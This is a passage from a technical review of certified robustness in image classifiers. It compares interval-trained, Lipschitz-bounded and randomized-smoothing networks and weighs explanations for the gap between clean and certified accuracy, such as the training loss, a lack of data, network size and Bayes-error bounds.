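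Certifying zero out of ten images is weak evidence that the teachers cannot be certified, because the true share could be as high as about 26%. De Palma ran a similar comparison on 500 images with a limit of 600 seconds per image. The adversarially trained teachers for CIFAR-10 reached a certified accuracy of 1.2% at 2/255 and 0.0% at 8/255, which confirms the result for that dataset. The TinyImageNet teacher can be certified on a substantial share of images, reaching 17.4%, about half of its student's 32.6% on the same images.

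### What the interval loss does to a network

The teacher and the student differ in several ways, so comparing them does not show which part of the training lowers accuracy. Melis and colleagues tested this more directly by using the same teacher for two students, one trained with the interval loss and one without it. At 8/255, the student without it had 77.08% clean and 41.64% attacked accuracy, while the student with it had 53.49% and 36.46%. The interval loss therefore lowered clean accuracy by 23.6 points and attacked accuracy by 5.2 points, but gave a certified accuracy of 35.6%. At 2/255, where the interval loss has a weight of only 0.01 instead of 0.5, it lowered clean and attacked accuracy by 9.4 and 5.2 points.

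On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, the student network's accuracy under attack falls along with its clean accuracy. If the network were simply trading accuracy for robustness, its accuracy under attack would rise, so the gain is mostly in how much of its robustness can be proved. This agrees with the earlier finding that interval training penalises the cancellation between units that a network needs to compute complicated functions.

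Some of the loss is avoidable. Averaged over six training runs at a radius of 2/255, De Palma found that adding a robust teacher to CC-IBP raised clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6%, attacked accuracy from 69.0% to 70.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255, the teacher raised clean accuracy by one point and left the other two figures roughly unchanged. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius, since SortNet does better there, but does not test this explanation.

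Certified accuracy also peaks at an intermediate weight on the interval loss. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues lowered this weight in steps from 0.05 to 0.0005. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose as the weight fell. Certified accuracy rose at first too, but below a certain weight it dropped sharply because the networks became too hard for the verifier.

### The cost of robustness without a certificate

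The teachers are less accurate than ordinary networks, so an accuracy loss measured against a teacher leaves out the accuracy already lost to adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this earlier loss for 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, which does not require a certificate. The table shows how many points lower the models' clean accuracy is, on average, than each of four references. The last column covers only models for which Bunzel found an ordinary network of exactly the same design, and gives their number in brackets.

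| Benchmark | Models | Best ordinary model | Median ordinary model | Same or similar design | Same design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30) |

On ImageNet, the choice of reference model more than doubles the apparent loss of accuracy. The best ordinary model, a large image-and-text model called CoCa, has a clean accuracy of 91.0%. Part of the 17.9-point loss therefore reflects CoCa's size and training data. Bunzel tried to exclude models with extra training data, but the best figure stayed at 91.0%, so the filter evidently did not remove CoCa.

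Comparisons within one design are better suited to measuring the effect of adversarial training, but they also have weaknesses. For 94 models, Bunzel had to use a counterpart with a related design, which was sometimes smaller. The most robust model for ℓ2 changes appears to beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.17 points, but it has 70 layers and the counterpart has 40. Some robust models also had extra training data. Both differences make the loss of accuracy from adversarial training look smaller than it is.

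Melis and colleagues trained a student with AD-CERT's seven-layer design to copy the outputs of the 2/255 teacher on unaltered images only. It reached 89.9% clean accuracy, so the design can do at least that well. Compared with this network, AD-CERT loses 36.2 points of clean accuracy at 8/255, whereas it loses 19.9 compared with its 8/255 teacher. Adversarial training had already lowered that teacher's accuracy by the other 16.3 points. The 2/255 teacher had lost only 1.2 points, so nearly all of the loss at 2/255 comes from training for certification.

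Network size also matters. The most robust CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel lists for 8/255 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% attacked accuracy, compared with 73.6% and 42.0% for the seven-layer teacher. Part of the gap between certified networks and the best uncertified ones is therefore already present in their teachers. However, attacked accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and nobody has proved how robust the large model is.

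Robust models now lose less clean accuracy than they once did. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, and that of ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 models rose from 87.1% in 2018 to 91.4% in 2024. These averages cover different designs and few models per year, but they show that early robust models lost more accuracy than was necessary on these datasets.

### Whether the data force a trade-off

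For some data, no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove this for a simple constructed dataset and argue that the same tension exists in practice. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) set out a version with concrete numbers. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

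x₀ = y with probability 0.9 and −y with probability 0.1,

x₁, …, x_d are normal with mean 10y/√d and standard deviation 1.

With d = 10,000, each weak feature has a mean of only 0.1 or −0.1, so on its own it hardly reveals the label. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds ten standard deviations, and a classifier that uses this average is almost always right. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.2 toward the other class's mean, that classifier is almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only x₀ is right 90% of the time, with or without the attack.

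No classifier can avoid this choice. Consider inputs with x₀ = 1 whose weak features point to class −1. Without an attack, these are the 10% of class −1 in which the strong feature is misleading. Under attack, the 90% of class +1 with a correct strong feature look the same. The classifier has to treat the two groups alike, so each point of clean accuracy it gains on the misleading inputs lowers its accuracy under attack by nine points. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 9% accuracy under this attack.

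The example works because the two classes overlap once an attacker may move each feature by 0.2. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang and co-authors checked four image datasets for this kind of overlap and found that the distance between images of different classes was much larger than the changes attacks usually make. This means a robust and accurate classifier exists, as the theorem by Huster and colleagues also implies. It can assign each input to the nearest class, since a small change leaves an image closest to its own class. Yang and co-authors also constructed neural networks with high accuracy and robustness on some of these datasets to show that networks can represent such classifiers.

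This counters the claim that a trade-off is unavoidable on such images at the usual radii, with two reservations. The distances come from finite collections of images, so unseen images of different classes may lie closer together. The nearest-class rule also requires knowing every image in each class, whereas a learner has only the training images.

At larger radii, the data can make a trade-off between clean and certified accuracy unavoidable. In an experiment by Tramèr and colleagues, changes within the radius turned many MNIST digits into other digits.

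### The Bayes-error bound

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that some images have no certain label. A photograph that looks like a cat may show the back of a dog. If 60% of the animals that produce such a picture are cats, even the best classifier is wrong about 40% of them. The Bayes error is the average of this unavoidable error over all inputs:

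Bayes error = the average over x of [1 − the largest class probability at x].

To account for robustness, Zhang and Sun blur the data distribution by spreading each input evenly over the ball of allowed changes around it. Blurring mixes the classes near their borders, which raises the Bayes error. They use the blurred distribution and the inputs near class borders to derive an upper bound on any classifier's certified accuracy, which is 67.49% for CIFAR-10.

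A one-dimensional example shows how the loss in accuracy depends on the gap between classes. Suppose that class A fills the interval from 0 to 1, class B fills the interval from 1 to 2, and the radius is 0.1. If the decision boundary is at 1, a change within the radius can push any input between 0.9 and 1.1 across it. These inputs make up 10% of the data, and moving the boundary does not reduce the loss. If a gap of 0.3 separates the two classes, a boundary in the middle of the gap is more than 0.1 from every input, so no accuracy is lost.

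The bound for CIFAR-10 therefore assumes that the classes overlap or nearly touch, while Yang and co-authors found them far apart. Their finding comes from a sample, so it cannot rule out overlap among unseen images. CIFAR-10 gives each image only one label, which does not directly show how uncertain that label is, so Zhang and Sun have to estimate the class probabilities. Errors in these estimates change the bound.

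Zhang and Sun compare the bound with certified accuracies that rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. The 2017 figure comes from the extended Wong and Kolter method at radius 2/255, so the bound presumably applies to that radius. AD-CERT now certifies 65.1% at 2/255, which is 2.4 points below the bound. The best RobustBench model keeps 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, four times that radius. If the bound is correct, AutoAttack must have missed harmful changes on at least 7.8% of the test images. This is possible, but a certified accuracy a few points above today's best would directly refute the estimated bound.

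The limit on accuracy is higher when a classifier only has to be right for most changes to the input within the radius, rather than all of them. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) relates the smallest possible error under this weaker requirement to the limit for ordinary certificates at a much smaller radius. Even if the Bayes-error argument holds, much of the limit on certified accuracy would therefore come from requiring the decision to stay the same under every change.

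### How many examples a robust classifier needs

A robust classifier may exist and still be very hard to learn. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove for a simple data model that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. This holds for any training algorithm or type of network, because the examples contain too little information. They found a similar gap in experiments on popular image datasets. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) adds that the size of the gap depends on how the data are distributed, so the theorem can't be used to estimate it for photographs.

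Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, give an extreme example. Each input has d values. The first d − 1 are each randomly +1 or −1, and an unknown rule φ determines the label from them. The last value is the label multiplied by a tiny number.

An accurate classifier only needs the sign of the last value. An attacker can set that value to zero with a tiny change, so a robust classifier has to learn φ. Because φ can be any rule, the label of one combination of +1s and −1s gives no information about the label of another, and the learner can only guess on combinations that did not occur in training.

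For a training set of 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's, the construction uses d = 23, which gives about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, so robust accuracy averaged over all rules is at most 50.6%, barely better than guessing. Yet for every rule there is a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a linear classifier that uses the last value has 100% clean accuracy.

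Real images are less difficult than this, because similar images usually belong to the same class. Prach and Lampert also prove that a finite amount of data always suffices if a classifier with an ℓ∞ margin exists, but for a margin of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, the number of examples they prove sufficient has about 3,700 digits. Neither theorem predicts how much data a photograph classifier needs.

Their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are more informative, and in them more training data reliably improved robust performance. They also found directions in which CIFAR-10 images hardly vary but which still contain enough information for good clean accuracy. A robust classifier can't rely on this information because small changes can erase it, as they erase the last value in the constructed example.

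Prach and Lampert also report that Lipschitz-bounded networks can fit the training images robustly and fail mainly on new ones. This seems to conflict with the earlier observation that LiResNet could not overfit the CIFAR-10 training images. The designs differ, but Prach and Lampert also usually trained for 3,000 passes through the data, so the networks in the other experiments may have trained too briefly. If so, the poor results that researchers have blamed on inflexible networks are at least partly due to too little data and training.

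### What more data and larger networks change

Hu and colleagues vary the data and network size in their LipNeXt experiments. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with and without diffusion-generated images, and the figures they list for BRONet. The gap is clean accuracy minus certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255.

| Network | Generated images | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Gap at 108/255 |
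|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 68 million parameters | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% | 39.1 |
| BRONet, 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% | 32.7 |
| LipNeXt, 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% | 35.6 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% | 41.7 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 54.9% | 33.3 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% | 36.9 |

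For a network of fixed size, adding generated images to the training data raised certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by about twelve points and clean accuracy by three to six, as one would expect if robust learning needs more examples. Without the generated images, the wider LipNeXt had higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy at this radius, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. With the images, going from 256 to 512 million parameters raised both figures, but clean accuracy rose much more.

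The pattern for model size is the same on ImageNet. On a subset of 400 classes at radius 1, widening LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. The gap grew from 17.6 to 21.7 points, while the certified share of correctly classified images only rose from 57% to 58%. On the full dataset, increasing the parameter count from one to two billion left the gap almost unchanged at both radii.

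Generated images helped less on ImageNet. They raised BRONet's clean accuracy and its certified accuracy at 36/255 by about three points each, so the gap stayed at about 12 points. ImageNet has many more real images than CIFAR-10, so generated ones may add less, but no experiment has isolated the reason.

The gap between clean and certified accuracy is a poor measure of progress on its own. In the 400-class experiments, the network with the smallest gap, 8.3 points, had only eight layers and the lowest accuracy, both clean (30.7%) and certified (22.4%). Extra capacity can raise both accuracies and still widen the gap.

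### Ranking the causes for each family

For interval-trained ReLU networks, the evidence is strongest that certified training itself lowers clean accuracy, because removing the interval loss restores most of what was lost. The next strongest evidence is for real fragility. Successful attacks prove that 17.0% of test images at 8/255 and 10.8% at 2/255 are correctly classified but vulnerable, though the experiments do not show how much of this comes from a lack of data and how much from the small network. Loose proofs in the final check account for at most 0.85 points of the gap at 8/255 and 3.31 at 2/255. The theorems on the limits of intervals and relaxations concern constructed cases and explain no measured part of the gap. The evidence is weakest for an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness at these radii, since the teachers have both higher clean accuracy and higher accuracy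 under attack.

A lack of training data is the clearest limit on **Lipschitz-bounded networks**, at least on CIFAR-10, where generated images helped two different designs. The training radius also has a large effect. When Hu and colleagues train the largest LipNeXt for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255, it loses 16 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet. Limited expressive power is now a less convincing explanation, because sorting networks can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and Prach and Lampert have fitted the training data robustly.

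The LipNeXt results don't include accuracy under attack, so it is unclear how much certified accuracy these networks lose because a global Lipschitz constant gives a loose bound. The loss could be large, since the best ℓ2 model in Bunzel's comparison keeps 87.3% accuracy under attack at radius 0.5, while LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42. But the two networks differ in design and training, and the 87.3% figure may be too high.

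In randomized smoothing, noise is the best-supported cause of the gap. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) list a clean accuracy for standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 of 75.3% at σ = 0.25 and 65.2% at σ = 0.5. The quality of the base classifier matters about as much. Sun and colleagues reached 86.6% at σ = 0.25 with a system that benefited from a pretrained denoiser and classifier.

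These results do not measure how much smoothing loses on real images by using only the class probabilities in its certificate. For ℓ∞ changes to large images, improving the base classifier does not remove the factor of √d lost in converting the radius.
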